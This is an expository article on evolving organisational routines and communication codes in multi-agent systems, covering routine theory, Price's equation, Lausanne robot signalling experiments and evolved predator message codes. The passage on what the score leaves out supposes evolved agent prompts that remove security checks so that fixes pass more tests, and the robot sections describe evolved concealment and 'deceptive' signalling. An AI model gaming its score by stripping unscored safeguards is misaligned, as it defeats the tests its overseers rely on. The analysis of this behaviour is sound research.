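# Evolutionary selection of organisational routines in multi-agent systems

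## What it means for a routine to evolve

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that work on a task together, each observing, deciding and acting for itself. The group needs shared ways of working that set who speaks to whom, in what form, and what each member does next. Designers mostly write these by hand, but they can also evolve them by making several versions, measuring how well groups perform under each one, copying the best with small changes, and repeating. Economists proposed something similar for business firms decades before anyone tried it on language models, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

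Suppose three software agents repair faults in a program. A reader takes in a user's fault report, a repairer writes a fix, and a tester tries it. Each agent is a large language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) with tools and standing instructions, called a prompt. The designer is not sure how the reader should hand the report to the repairer, so she writes four versions of the handoff rule and runs the team under each one on fifty reports drawn at random.

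| Handoff rule | Average length of the handoff | Fixes that pass the tests, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the whole report | 200 words | 21 |
| Send one line | 20 words | 18 |
| Send a summary and the steps that reproduce the fault | 60 words | 31 |
| Send a summary and a guess at the cause | 40 words | 26 |

She keeps the rule that scored 31, drops the others, has a language model rewrite the kept rule in four ways, and runs the team again on fresh reports. After ten rounds, the team fixes 40 of 50 faults. The rising score does not establish that the handoff rule evolved. The model that rewrote the rule may be good at writing handoff rules, in which case the team would have improved without any culling. Some of the early winners may also have been tested on an easy batch of reports.

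### Routines, procedures, conventions and protocols

Researchers who study organisations define a routine as a recognisable, repeated pattern of interdependent actions by several actors. *Beyond Routines as Things* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2016) uses nearly these words, with examples ranging from newspaper printing to the handoff of patients in intensive care. Interdependence separates a routine from a habit, such as an agent always opening the newest file first. The handoff between the reader and the repairer in the example is a routine because the repairer's work depends on what the reader sends.

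A standard operating procedure is a routine written down as steps, roles and handoffs. The four rules in the table are fragments of one.

A convention is a shared practice that works because everyone follows it, although a different practice could have worked too. Drivers, for example, have a strong reason to keep to the same side of the road as other drivers. Similarly, the three agents could refer to faults by number or by name, as long as they all use the same system. Conventions are therefore hard to improve one agent at a time. An agent that switches to a better labelling scheme alone is misunderstood and scores worse, which is one reason to score whole groups rather than individuals.

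A communication protocol is the set of rules that fixes who sends what to whom, when, in what form and with what meaning. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) defines a protocol in computer science terms, as specifying the format, sequence and meaning of messages. Engineering standards such as MCP (Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data) and A2A (Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another) are also protocols, but their publishers set them in advance so that systems from different makers can connect. An evolving protocol, by contrast, differs from group to group and changes with the groups' results.

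### Firms, and the problem of deliberate change

The idea that routines evolve comes mainly from Nelson and Winter (1982). In *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, they set out to replace the textbook firm, which always picks the most profitable course, with a firm that mostly repeats what it has done before. They described routines, which hold the firm's capabilities, as its "genes". Much of the knowledge in routines is tacit, meaning that people can act on it without being able to state it in full, so routines persist and rivals copy them imperfectly. When results disappoint, the firm searches for a modified or new routine. Chance affects what it finds, much as it does in genetic mutation, and the market then sorts good results from bad.

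Routines do not copy themselves as well as genes do. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) describes several ways a routine can pass from one firm to another: employees change jobs, consultants carry practices with them, a state or trade association imposes a rule, or one firm imitates another. Successful transfers typically combine written instructions with much personal example and advice, and the receiving firm must be flexible enough to absorb the practice. Software removes most of this difficulty because a designer can copy a prompt exactly, at no cost, into a thousand groups of agents.

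The other weak point in the analogy, which is harder to dismiss, is that managers change a routine because they think the change will help, whereas genetic mutation takes no account of what the organism needs. Managers diagnose problems, make plans and hire people to tell them what is wrong. If firms redesign their routines on purpose, it seems odd to credit the result to selection. Hodgson (2002), in *Darwinism in economics*, lists among the standing objections to Darwinian accounts of the economy that they leave no room for human intention.

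The usual reply is that selection does not depend on where the variants came from. Hodgson and Knudsen allow that variation may arise "by accident, experiment or design", and their definition of selection does not mention its origin. In that definition, a set of entities interacts with its environment and is followed by a later set whose members sufficiently resemble some of the earlier ones. How common each kind is in the later set depends on how the properties of the earlier entities fared in that environment. The four handoff rules satisfy this definition even if an engineer wrote every one of them for good reasons. She could not tell beforehand which three would score worse than the fourth.

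In his later paper *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*, Nelson (1995) accepts a limited role for purpose in evolutionary change. He describes an evolutionary process as having partly random variation, a mechanism that systematically winnows it, and inertia that preserves what survives. New variation may favour changes that seem appropriate to the circumstances. He excludes both entirely random change and the execution of a detailed plan, such as constructing a building from a finished blueprint.

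So deliberate variation and selection seem able to coexist, but this leaves open how much selection contributed in any given case. If the engineer's first idea is nearly always her best, testing the other three adds little, and the credit belongs to her. This applies even more strongly when a language model writes the variants, because it was trained on a great deal of text about how teams should communicate.

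### A rule and its performance

The wording of a handoff rule can differ from what the recipient of a badly written report actually does. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, drew a similar distinction, adapted from the sociologist Bruno Latour. The ostensive aspect of a routine is what people ordinarily think of as its structure. The performative aspect is the specific actions that specific people take, at specific times and places, when they carry it out. They argued against the view that routines only make organisations inert. If each performance can differ from the last, a routine can also be a source of change.

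The ostensive aspect of a routine is not quite the same as a written procedure, because the people who enact the pattern may never have put it into words. Feldman and colleagues add in their later restatement that people keep a variation for many reasons, such as its being more effective, easier, more familiar, more fun, or a better fit with another routine. A firm therefore applies many informal criteria at once, whereas a breeding experiment usually uses a single score.

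The distinction matters in practice for software agents, because the designer typically copies the text but scores the performance. Suppose the winning rule tells the reader to include the steps that reproduce the fault, but the reader leaves them out whenever the report is long. The group's score then reflects what the reader did, and the next generation inherits an instruction that it may also ignore. Conversely, if the repairer finds it useful to ask one question before starting, that practice is lost when the run ends unless someone writes it into the rule. Copying a winning prompt also preserves any pointless sentences in it.

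In Hodgson and Knudsen's account, people pass on habits indirectly. One person's behaviour leads another to behave likewise, and the second person then forms a habit of their own. Improvisations and mistakes can therefore spread without anyone writing them down.

Biology has a version of the same problem. In Nelson's summary of the standard theory, selection acts on organisms rather than directly on genes, and it changes genes systematically only because they influence the organism's traits strongly enough. Prompts must likewise have a strong enough influence on what agents do. If agents disregard their rules, differences in score don't reflect differences in the rules, and choosing the best-scoring text amounts to choosing one at random. An experimenter can check whether a rule affects behaviour by reading the transcripts, or by deleting the rule to see whether anything changes.

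### The three conditions

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) bred the prompts of competing language-model agents. They take their conditions for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: variation, inheritance and differential copying.

Variation means that the versions of a routine differ in ways that affect what the agents do. Four paraphrases of one instruction are a single routine if the agents act the same way under each.

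Inheritance means that a copy resembles its source because of the source. Hodgson and Knudsen take this from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who counts Y as a replicate of X if the two are similar in relevant respects and X helped to produce Y in a way responsible for the similarity. The causal condition is important for language models because two generations of agents can resemble each other without inheritance. Both may write their handoffs as numbered lists, for example, because the same underlying model tends to produce them whatever the earlier prompt contained. Copying must also be faithful enough, since a rewriting step that scrambles every rule destroys whatever the previous round of testing found.

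Differential copying means that some versions leave more copies than others because of their properties. If the designer drew lots to choose which rule to keep, one rule would still leave four copies and the others none, but the rules' properties would not explain the difference.

The geneticist George Price, whose general theory of selection Hodgson and Knudsen build on, found an equation that separates what copying does from what rewriting does. Let $z$ be some measured trait of a version, $w$ the number of copies it leaves, and $\Delta z$ the average difference between a version and its own copies. With bars and $\mathrm{E}$ standing for averages over the versions, the average trait changes by

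$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The first term is the covariance between the trait and the number of copies. The second is the change that occurs during copying.

Let $z$ be the length of the handoff. Handoffs under the four rules in the table average 80 words. Only the 60-word rule leaves any copies, and it leaves four, so $\bar{w}$ is 1 and the first term is 60 − 80 = −20. Suppose the model doing the rewriting tends to add material, so that the four new versions produce handoffs of 75 words on average. The second term is then +15, and the average falls from 80 words to 75. Someone who compared only the two averages would miss that selection strongly favoured shorter handoffs and that rewriting cancelled most of its effect.

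The covariance does not show why the 60-word rule won. The reproduction steps probably mattered more than the word count, and length was selected as a correlated trait because it was linked to them.

### Other ways for a routine to change

*Directed revision* means diagnosing a routine's failures and editing it, without any competition between versions. Nelson's example is a house builder who starts with a tentative design, sees its implications during construction, and revises the plan where the existing work permits. He is willing to call this evolution because the builder's judgement selects among possible designs, even though only one gets built. There is a case for a stricter definition that requires competition, because when several versions run side by side, the losing versions show what would have happened without the change. When a single version improves under revision, there is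 no such comparison, and the improvement could equally be due to easier tasks or a better underlying model.

*Individual learning* is change inside an agent during its own lifetime. Nelson uses the example of someone learning chess, and points out that the equations for learning have basically the same form as those for an evolving population, with probabilities of actions in place of shares of the population. But learning stores the improvement in the agent itself. A repairer that remembers last week's faults gets better at fixing them, and a designer who replaces it with a fresh copy loses the gain unless something else carries it over. Pilgrim and colleagues ruled out learning by design, using agents that had no memory, received no feedback, and did not know the rule that decided their payment.

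*Random drift* is change in the make-up of a population caused by chance in which members are copied. Pilgrim and colleagues started populations of twenty agents with different prompts, removed two agents at random in every round, and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen survivors. After 25 rounds, an average of 6.7 of the twenty founding lines remained, and the largest held 32% of the population, even though the quality of the prompts had no effect on which agents were removed or copied. So if one family of rules takes over a population, that alone is weak evidence that the rules work well, particularly if the population is small.

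Noisy scores also cause drift. In the opening example, the top-scoring rule beat the runner-up by 31 fixes to 26. With fifty independent reports for each rule, the standard error of that difference is about five fixes, so a gap of this size would occur fairly often between two equally good rules.

*Mutation bias* is a tendency of the rewriting step to push versions in one direction even without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues had a language model rewrite each parent prompt, asking only for variation. Agents went from using 310 tokens per problem (a token is a word or part of a word) to 383 in populations with random removal, and from 312 to 443 in populations where wrong answers led to bankruptcy. The two groups did not differ significantly in the final round (p = 0.212), so Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute the second rise to selection. They also do not claim to have demonstrated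 a mutation bias, because the rise under random removal was not significant over ten runs.

Random removal of this sort is a neutral control because it keeps copying and mutation but makes survival independent of the score. In Price's equation, it makes the covariance zero on average and leaves the second term in place. A difference between the selected and neutral populations can be attributed to selection only to the extent that it exceeds the variation drift produces from run to run. The unchanged starting prompt is a poorer comparison, because it shows only that the population changed.

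Neutral controls are far better than none, but they have their own difficulties. One is that the neutral prompts may be rewritten more often than the selected ones. Pilgrim and colleagues replaced two agents per round in the neutral runs to match or exceed the turnover in their markets. The market that punished errors replaced only 0.74 per round, so its prompts went through fewer rewrites, and the comparison may well overstate how much of that market's rise in tokens rewriting alone would have caused. A subtler difficulty is that the rewriting model's bias can depend on the text. A model that pads short prompts may trim long ones, and selected and neutral populations soon contain different texts.

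### What the score leaves out

The fitness signal is the measured score that determines which versions leave copies. In the opening example, it is the number of fixes that pass the tests. The designer wants a program that works, and she uses the tests as a proxy for that.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people optimise for it. Pilgrim and colleagues, citing David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, write that optimising a proxy can weaken its correlation with the purpose it stood for.

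Suppose the designer also wants fixes to leave the program's security checks alone, but no test covers this. Among her four handwritten rules, passing tests and preserving the checks probably go together, since a rule that produces careful fixes helps with both. Ten rounds of rewriting then produce versions she would never have written, including one that has the reader suggest removing whatever blocks the failing step. Fixes made under it pass more tests, some because a security check is gone. She could not have predicted this from the correlation among the first four rules, because none of them led to anything similar. A search for high scores tends to find such rules if they exist, since sacrificing something unscored is often an easy way to raise the score.

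If protecting a value omitted from the score lowers that score, selection removes the value. If protecting it makes no difference to the score, selection does not preserve it, and it can be lost over many rewrites through drift or mutation bias. The value is safe only where it happens to help the score, and perhaps not for long even there. These losses can occur even when no agent wants to cheat or knows what the score is.

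Adding the security checks to the score would fix this omission, but it would require deciding how many passing tests a security check is worth. There will be other things she did not think to list. A designer can at least measure some of them without selecting on them, so that a decline is visible before the tenth round.

To show that a group's routine has evolved, an experimenter therefore has to specify what varies between groups, whether that is one agent's prompt, a whole procedure or the pattern of who talks to whom. The experimenter also has to establish what passes to the copies and whether the agents act on it. The report should state whether the score measures a single agent's performance or the group's, what signal it is based on, and what that signal misses. It should also include a control, because without one, selection, a capable editor and luck explain a rising score about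 equally well.

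## Robot colonies that evolved light signals

In the 2000s, engineers and biologists in Lausanne bred colonies of small robots that could communicate only by switching a blue light on and off. All the variation came from random changes to a few dozen numbers, so the results can't be explained by the skill of an editor choosing the changes. The experiments come close to isolating the effect of selection on how a group communicates, and the outcome depended heavily on whose success the experimenters rewarded.

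### The arena and the four treatments

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues simulated colonies of ten wheeled robots in a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light. A robot could see them from anywhere but could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper under each. Twenty times a second, a robot gained a point if it was on the food's paper and lost a point if it was on the poison's. Each colony went through ten one-minute trials, and its score was the average of its members' scores.

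Every robot also had a ring around its body that could shine blue and a camera that picked up blue light from all sides. Shining did not count towards the score or use anything up. But a robot that lit up while it fed helped the others find the food, which put its own place at risk. Only eight of the ten robots fitted around the food at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away.

A small neural network controlled each robot. Its ten inputs were a food sensor, a poison sensor, and the amounts of red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. Its three outputs set the speeds of the two tracks and switched the light on or off. Thirty connections joined the inputs to the outputs, and eight bits of the robot's genome encoded the strength of each connection. These 240 bits, which were random in the first generation, determined how the robot reacted to what it sensed, including when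 it turned on its light and whether it drove towards or away from blue light.

Each population consisted of 100 colonies, with 1,000 robots in total. After each generation, 200 of the robots became the parents of the next. The program paired their genomes, occasionally spliced a pair together, and flipped each digit with a probability of 1%.

Floreano and colleagues varied relatedness and the level of selection. A colony consisted of either ten clones with identical genomes or ten unrelated robots drawn at random. Under individual selection, the parents were the 200 robots with the highest individual scores, regardless of colony. Under colony selection, the parents were all the members of the 20 best colonies, including any that had contributed little. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times from fresh random genomes, for 500 generations, and repeated the whole set with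 the blue lights disabled.

| Treatment | Colony score with lights disabled | Effect of working lights | What the robots did with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, colony selection | Highest | Gain | Signalled food in 12 runs, poison in 8 |
| Clones, individual selection | Intermediate | Gain | Similar signals, but weak ones for poison |
| Unrelated, colony selection | Lowest | Gain | Similar signals, but weak ones for poison |
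| Unrelated, individual selection | Intermediate | Loss | Shone mostly away from the food |

The two intermediate scores did not differ significantly. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) reports that, in a version of the experiment whose controllers had one extra input, working lights raised colony performance by between 7.1% and 16.7% in three of the four treatments and lowered it by 4.7% in the other.

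The experiment had no neutral control, in which survival does not depend on the score. Such a control would probably have added little about foraging, because random mutations without selection only scramble a controller. The colonies with disabled lights also became good foragers over 500 generations, so the extra gain in the other colonies must come from the lights. With twenty runs per treatment, luck is also an unlikely explanation.

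### How an inferior signal persisted

Two signalling codes evolved among clones under colony selection. In 12 runs, the robots lit up mainly near the food, and robots elsewhere drove towards blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those eight they steered away from blue. Both codes gave robots useful information, but colonies that signalled food averaged 259.6 points, while those that signalled poison averaged 197.0. Floreano and colleagues think this is because a feeding robot stays in place and can keep signalling. Its blue light also remains visible when the crowd around the food hides the food's red light.

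Once a code was well established, no population in this treatment switched to the other code during the last 200 generations. Suppose a colony signals poison and avoids blue light, and a mutation makes its members light up at the food instead. They now drive one another away from the food. If a mutation makes them approach blue light while they still signal poison, they attract one another to the poison. Either change would raise the score if the other were already in place, but each lowers the score on its own, and selection removes it before the matching change appears.

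The inferior code survived because of a mismatch between sending and receiving, which depend on different connections in the network. Copying whole groups does not correct this mismatch. An agent can rarely improve a convention alone, but that does not explain the result, because every mutation in a colony of clones reaches all ten members at once.

Poison signalling was less firmly established in the other two treatments where lights helped. Clones under individual selection signalled only 18.3% of the time when they detected poison, and unrelated robots under colony selection 24.0%, compared with 82.3% for clones under colony selection. Three runs with clones under individual selection and one with unrelated robots under colony selection switched to signalling food in the last 200 generations. So populations could still abandon poison signalling, the worse code, while their members used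 it only weakly, but could no longer do so where it worked better.

Someone who ran the most successful treatment only once would have had roughly a two-in-five chance of getting the worse code. They could not have detected this from a rising score, only from several independent runs, which is probably the experiment's most useful lesson for a designer.

### Unrelated robots concealed the food

In the fourth treatment, unrelated robots under individual selection tended to shine when they were far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 runs they still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues called this deceptive signalling. They proposed that blue light had at first reliably indicated food and that robots later exploited the attraction to draw competitors away.

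In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) first forced robots to emit blue light at random half of the time, wherever they were. As the robots became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so from the third generation on the light was significantly stronger near the food than elsewhere. After generation 9, the robots had evolved to approach the light. At this stage the light was a cue, a by-product of behaviour that happens to carry information.

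That helps explain how communication can start. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* points out that a signal without a response, or a response without a signal, is useless or harmful, so selection can easily eliminate either. Here the robots had something worth responding to before any of them had evolved to signal.

Mitri and colleagues then let the light signals evolve. The information the light carried about the food's direction peaked at generation 16 and fell steeply until about generation 46. The robots came to emit less light everywhere, with the largest drop near the food, where light attracted competitors. The remaining light still weakly indicated the food's direction, and the robots remained slightly attracted to it until the end. In her thesis, Mitri concludes that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" and instead concealed information by suppressing the signal.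 "Deceptive" therefore seems too strong a word for the 2007 result, although the outcome was bad for the colony either way.

The robots never evolved to conceal the food completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never shone near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. As the light becomes less informative, robots respond to it less, so a robot that shines while feeding loses less, and selection against shining weakens. The direct evidence for the loop is modest. The correlation between the robots' attraction to light and the strength of selection against shining averaged 0.13 and was significant in 11 of 20 runs.

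Part of the remaining signalling also came from mutation bias, as random flips restored a behaviour that selection kept removing. When the experimenters cut mutation and splicing a hundredfold from generation 250, the frequency of shining near food fell by a third, from 0.12 to 0.08. The information available to other robots did not fall, however, because robots with fewer mutations foraged better and crowded more tightly around the food.

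### Selection within teams and between them

Unrelated robots in these experiments evolved concealment when each was scored on its own food, even though nobody rewarded concealment directly. Applying Price's equation to teams instead of single versions shows why.

Take teams of equal size. Let $Z_k$ be the share of team $k$ that has some trait, $W_k$ the average number of copies its members leave, and $\Delta Z_k$ the change in the trait's share from the team's members to their copies. Across all the teams, the trait's share changes by

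$$\Delta \bar{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W_k, Z_k)}{\bar{W}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(W_k\,\Delta Z_k)}{\bar{W}}$$

The first term measures selection between teams and is positive when teams with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers everything that happens within teams. If every copy is exact, it includes only competition between team-mates.

Now let the trait be honest reporting. Team A has eight honest reporters among its ten agents, and team B has two. Every agent benefits from honest team-mates, but honesty has a price. An agent leaves 1 copy, plus twice the honest share of its team, minus 0.5 if it is honest itself. (The fractions are averages.)

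| | Team A | Team B | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest share before | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Copies left by each honest agent | 2.1 | 0.9 | |
| Copies left by each other agent | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Honest copies | 16.8 | 1.8 | 18.6 |
| All copies | 22.0 | 13.0 | 35.0 |
| Honest share after | 0.764 | 0.138 | 0.531 |

The share of honest agents falls within each team, because an honest agent always leaves fewer copies than a dishonest team-mate. It still rises across the two teams combined, because team A, which has most of the honest agents, leaves 22 of the 35 copies.

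The average agent leaves 1.75 copies. Team A's members average 2.2 and team B's 1.3, so the covariance between teams is 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135, and dividing by 1.75 gives a between-team term of +0.077. The honest share falls by 0.036 inside team A and by 0.062 inside team B. Multiplying these falls by 2.2 and 1.3 gives −0.08 for each team, and dividing by 1.75 gives a within-team term of −0.046. The two terms add up to the observed rise of 0.031.

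The result depends on the difference between the teams. If each team starts with five honest agents, both leave the same number of copies, the between-team term is zero, and honesty falls from 0.50 to 0.429 in one round. Honest agents still help their teams as much as before, but this no longer favours honesty because both teams benefit equally.

The robot treatments alter these two terms. Members of a clonal colony are identical, so different types cannot compete within it, whichever level the experimenter selects on. With one fully honest team and one fully dishonest team, the honest share rises from 0.50 to 0.714. Colony selection among unrelated robots also removes the within-team term, because every member of a chosen colony is equally likely to become a parent. But colonies assembled at random resemble one another. For teams of ten drawn from a population that is half honest, the expected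 between-team term is about +0.021, a tenth of its value for clones. That fits the finding that unrelated robots under colony selection foraged worst when the lights were off, since their colonies varied too little for selection to have much effect.

Unrelated robots under individual selection have the same small between-team term but an expected within-team term of about −0.064, so honesty declines. The experimenters selected the top 20% rather than copying robots in proportion to their scores, so these numbers indicate the direction of each effect but don't predict its size in the experiment.

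### Degrees of relatedness

Members of most real groups are more closely related than strangers but less closely than clones. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, kept individual selection throughout and compared five degrees of relatedness, with 30 runs of each. Each colony now had eight robots, and there was room for six around the food. They defined relatedness as the probability that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. For example, a colony of seven clones and one outsider has a relatedness of 0.75.

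They also needed a measure of how well the light indicated where the food was. They took robots that had not yet reached the food and ranked the four quarters of each one's view from most to least blue. With $w_q$ as the share of the time that the food lay in the quarter ranked $q$, the reliability of the light is

$$R = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}, \qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} w_q \ln w_q$$

Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and $H_{\max}$ is its value when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter (about 1.39). If the food lies in the bluest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, $R$ is 0.32. A colony whose food always lay in the least blue quarter would score 1, because avoiding the light would then be a dependable way to find food.

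Reliability rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and so did performance (0.64). Performance stopped improving at a relatedness of 0.75, so one unrelated robot among seven clones did no measurable harm. Mitri and colleagues then repeated the experiment with robots that could emit blue light but not see it. The correlation between relatedness and performance fell to 0.12, which was not significant. This is good evidence that relatedness improved foraging through communication rather than by another route, such as more efficient selection for driving.

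Unrelated robots that could see the light performed worse than unrelated robots that could not. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to selection against the information that blind robots revealed by accident. That explains why the light became less reliable, but it hardly explains why the blind robots foraged better, since they could not have used the information. Perhaps the sighted robots lost time by following a light that had become nearly useless.

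How often the robots signalled was a poor guide to how useful the signals were. Among unrelated robots, colonies that signalled more performed worse (a correlation of −0.49), while among clones they performed better (0.88). There was no significant relation at the three intermediate degrees of relatedness. Counting a team's messages could be a similarly misleading way to judge its communication. When Mitri and colleagues penalised the robots slightly for signalling, frequency became a better guide, although more signalling still went with worse performance at the two lowest degrees of relatedness.

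### Which teams suited which tasks

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested every combination of the same two factors in tasks without signalling, in which ten tiny robots pushed tokens to a white wall. One robot could move a small token, but a large token needed at least two robots. Homogeneous teams consisted of clones, and mixed teams consisted of unrelated robots. Each combination went through 20 runs of 300 generations on each task.

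When all the tokens were small and each earned a point for the robot that delivered it, mixed teams under individual selection did best. This is probably because a mixed team tests ten genomes at once and a team of clones tests only one. When Waibel and colleagues equalised the number of genomes and the number of trials per genome, mixed teams under individual selection did no better than clones.

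When all the tokens were large and each one gave every team member a point, homogeneous teams did best, by up to 70%. Mixed teams did worse partly because a robot scored the same whether or not it pushed, so selection could not favour the good ones. But they still lagged behind after Waibel and colleagues equalised the number of genomes and gave points only to the two robots that moved each token. A robot in a mixed team has to coordinate with nine different partners, which change every generation, whereas a clone only has to work with copies of itself.

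The last task included both small and large tokens. A robot that focused on small tokens kept those points for itself and still got its share whenever its team-mates delivered a large one. Homogeneous teams again scored highest. Mixed teams under individual selection collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones.

A further experiment on this task shows how much the division of points among team members matters. For 300 generations, each of the two robots that moved a large token received five points, and mixed teams under individual selection evolved to favour large tokens. Then the rule changed so that each of the ten team members received one point. A large token was still worth ten points to the team, but the robots that moved it no longer earned more than the others. By generation 500, the teams were collecting a larger share of the small tokens than of the large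 ones, and the team score had fallen significantly. Selection had lowered the average robot's score because it favoured robots that scored higher than their competitors.

Mixed teams under team selection performed worst on the small-token task, and on all three tasks once the comparison was fair. Team selection discards good genomes in bad teams and copies bad genomes in good teams. Waibel and colleagues advise against combining mixed teams with team selection for cooperative tasks that need no specialists. They consider homogeneous teams the safe choice when the designer can't easily tell how much cooperation such a task requires.

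Waibel and colleagues found that the level of selection made no significant difference to homogeneous teams on any task. In the light experiment, however, clones scored higher under colony selection even with the lights off. Waibel and colleagues suggest that taking only the top scorers as parents, as the light experiment did, could favour genomes whose best robot does well but whose average robot does not. They still found no difference when they tried that method, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

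### From lights to written procedures

The results about levels of selection should carry over fairly well to teams of language models, because they depend on which agents are copied and whose success decides it, and very little on what the agents exchange. A designer who evolves the prompts of individual agents in mixed teams, scoring each agent by its own results, gives an advantage to agents that keep useful information to themselves. Giving every agent in a team the same prompt, or copying a team's prompts as a complete set, removes that advantage.

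Waibel and colleagues note that genetically identical agents may still do different jobs by each using a different part of their shared genome, as specialised cells do in a body. A standard operating procedure with separate instructions for a reader, a repairer and a tester works in the same way if the designer always copies it as a whole. However, most written procedures exist to divide labour, and neither group of experiments tested tasks that reward specialisation.

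A blue light that is either on or off also can't convey most of what a procedure contains, such as the order of steps, conditions and exceptions. The robots' genomes fixed their reactions directly, so these experiments can't show what happens when agents misread or ignore an inherited rule. Language models also start with a shared language, whereas the robots evolved both the signal and the response from random wiring.

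Lock-in might be weaker in written procedures. The robots were stuck with their signalling scheme because random mutation was very unlikely to change signal and response together in a compatible way. A language model that rewrites a handoff rule can change the sender's and receiver's instructions in a single edit. But it would have to try a different scheme while the current one still works, and a model that only checks the existing rule for faults may never do that.

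Evolving robots can also lose abilities that do not improve their scores. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe predator robots that became so good at catching prey robots that they lost the ability to detect and avoid walls. They nearly always caught the prey before they could hit a wall, so being able to avoid walls did not improve their scores. Floreano and Keller also warn that evolved robots may rely on peculiarities of the place where they evolved and do much worse elsewhere. One remedy they describe is to score each robot in several environments that differ in relevant ways, such as lighting or ground texture.

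## Message codes that emerge over generations of software agents

The Lausanne robots had one light each, which could evolve only a rough meaning, such as "food is near". Programs can exchange longer messages, and since the early 1990s researchers have bred or trained groups of software agents that develop their own codes. In several experiments from 2019 and 2020, newcomers learned the code by working with agents already in the group rather than getting it from a genome. A code learned this way can change over the generations even if the experimenter removes agents at random. Researchers can therefore ask how much of an improvement comes from selection and how much from turnover, the mere replacement of old agents by new ones.

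### Four predators and a message board

In *Talking Helps* (2000), Jim and Giles evolved a language for four software predators hunting one prey on a 30-by-30 grid with wraparound edges. The predators had to surround the prey on all four sides to capture it. All agents moved simultaneously, one square north, south, east or west, and agents that tried to enter the same square stayed where they were. A predator could sense the prey's rough distance and direction but could not see the other predators. The prey either moved at random or, in the linear version, chose one direction and kept to it. The linear prey was harder to catch because a predator directly behind it, moving at the same speed, could never close the gap.

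At every step, each predator wrote a string of $l$ binary symbols on a shared board, and all four read the whole board before they moved and wrote again. When $l = 1$, a predator's message carried no more information than a robot's blue light.

The genome was a lookup table. It had an entry for every combination of four distance bands, eight directions and $2^{4l}$ possible boards. Each entry held two bits for the next move and $l$ bits for the next string, so the length of the genome in bits was

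$$c = (2 + l) \times 4 \times 8 \times 2^{4l}$$

| Symbols per predator | Possible boards | Genome length in bits | Boards used against the linear prey, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 | 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 1,536 | 16 |
| 2 | 256 | 32,768 | 252 |

All four predators used the same genome, so, as in the clonal robot colonies, no predator could gain at a team-mate's expense. Each genome was tested from 100 random starting positions, with up to 5,000 steps per test, and scored one point per capture. A genome that caught the prey all 100 times received a bonus of 10,000 divided by its average number of steps, so an average of 200 steps gave a score of 150. Random genomes almost never catch anything, so Jim and Giles gave teams without a capture a fraction of a point for staying close to the prey and blocking its path. To choose each parent, the program drew five genomes at random and took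 the best. It then spliced pairs of parents, occasionally flipped bits, and stopped after 200 generations without improvement.

Jim and Giles showed that such a team is equivalent to a finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of internal states whose current state and input determine its output and next state. The contents of the board are the state, the predators' readings of the prey are the input, their moves are the output, and what they write sets the next state. Evolving the language therefore amounts to evolving a machine that solves the task.

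The predators needed a state because they had no memory of their own. A predator trying to move south senses the same things whether its path is clear or a team-mate is blocking it, so without the message board it makes the same move in both cases and may keep repeating it. The board lets its next move depend on what the others have written.

Predators that used longer strings caught the prey faster, although one symbol per predator worked as well as two against the random prey. A follow-up paper, *Learning Communication for Multi-agent Systems* (Giles and Jim, 2003), reports that none of the evolved predators that could not communicate could reliably catch the linear prey, whereas the communicating ones caught it every time. The communicating predators also beat several hand-written strategies, including one that assigned each predator a side of the prey and predicted the prey's path.

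It is less clear that the predators won by informing one another. A symbol on the board also serves as a reminder to the predator that wrote it, and the experiments did not include silent predators with a private memory of the same size. The hand-written predators often became deadlocked, and they did much better when they made some of their moves at random. The board may likewise have helped partly by breaking up repeated moves that led nowhere. The populations with larger languages were also larger (800 genomes for two symbols, against 100 for none), so more strategies were tested in each generation.

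Predators with larger languages needed more generations to evolve. Jim and Giles reduced this number by evolving predators with a small language first and then allowing longer strings. Predators that moved from one symbol to two in this way caught the linear prey about as quickly as those that began with two, but used an average of only 87 of the 256 possible boards, instead of 252. The gradual start thus produced a much simpler procedure, which capture scores alone would not have shown.

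Jim and Giles found even the simpler languages "very difficult, if not impossible" to explain, because the use of a symbol depended on what was already on the board. In one case, with the prey one square to the south, a predator moved south if the board read 1001 and west if it read 0111, and it wrote 1 both times. In the six entries that Jim and Giles printed, the predators wrote 0 when the prey was two squares away and 1 when it was one square away, but this may well be a coincidence, since the full table has 512 entries. They also noted that the language could not be reused on a different problem, because it was tied to how the predators hunted.

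### How a referential game works

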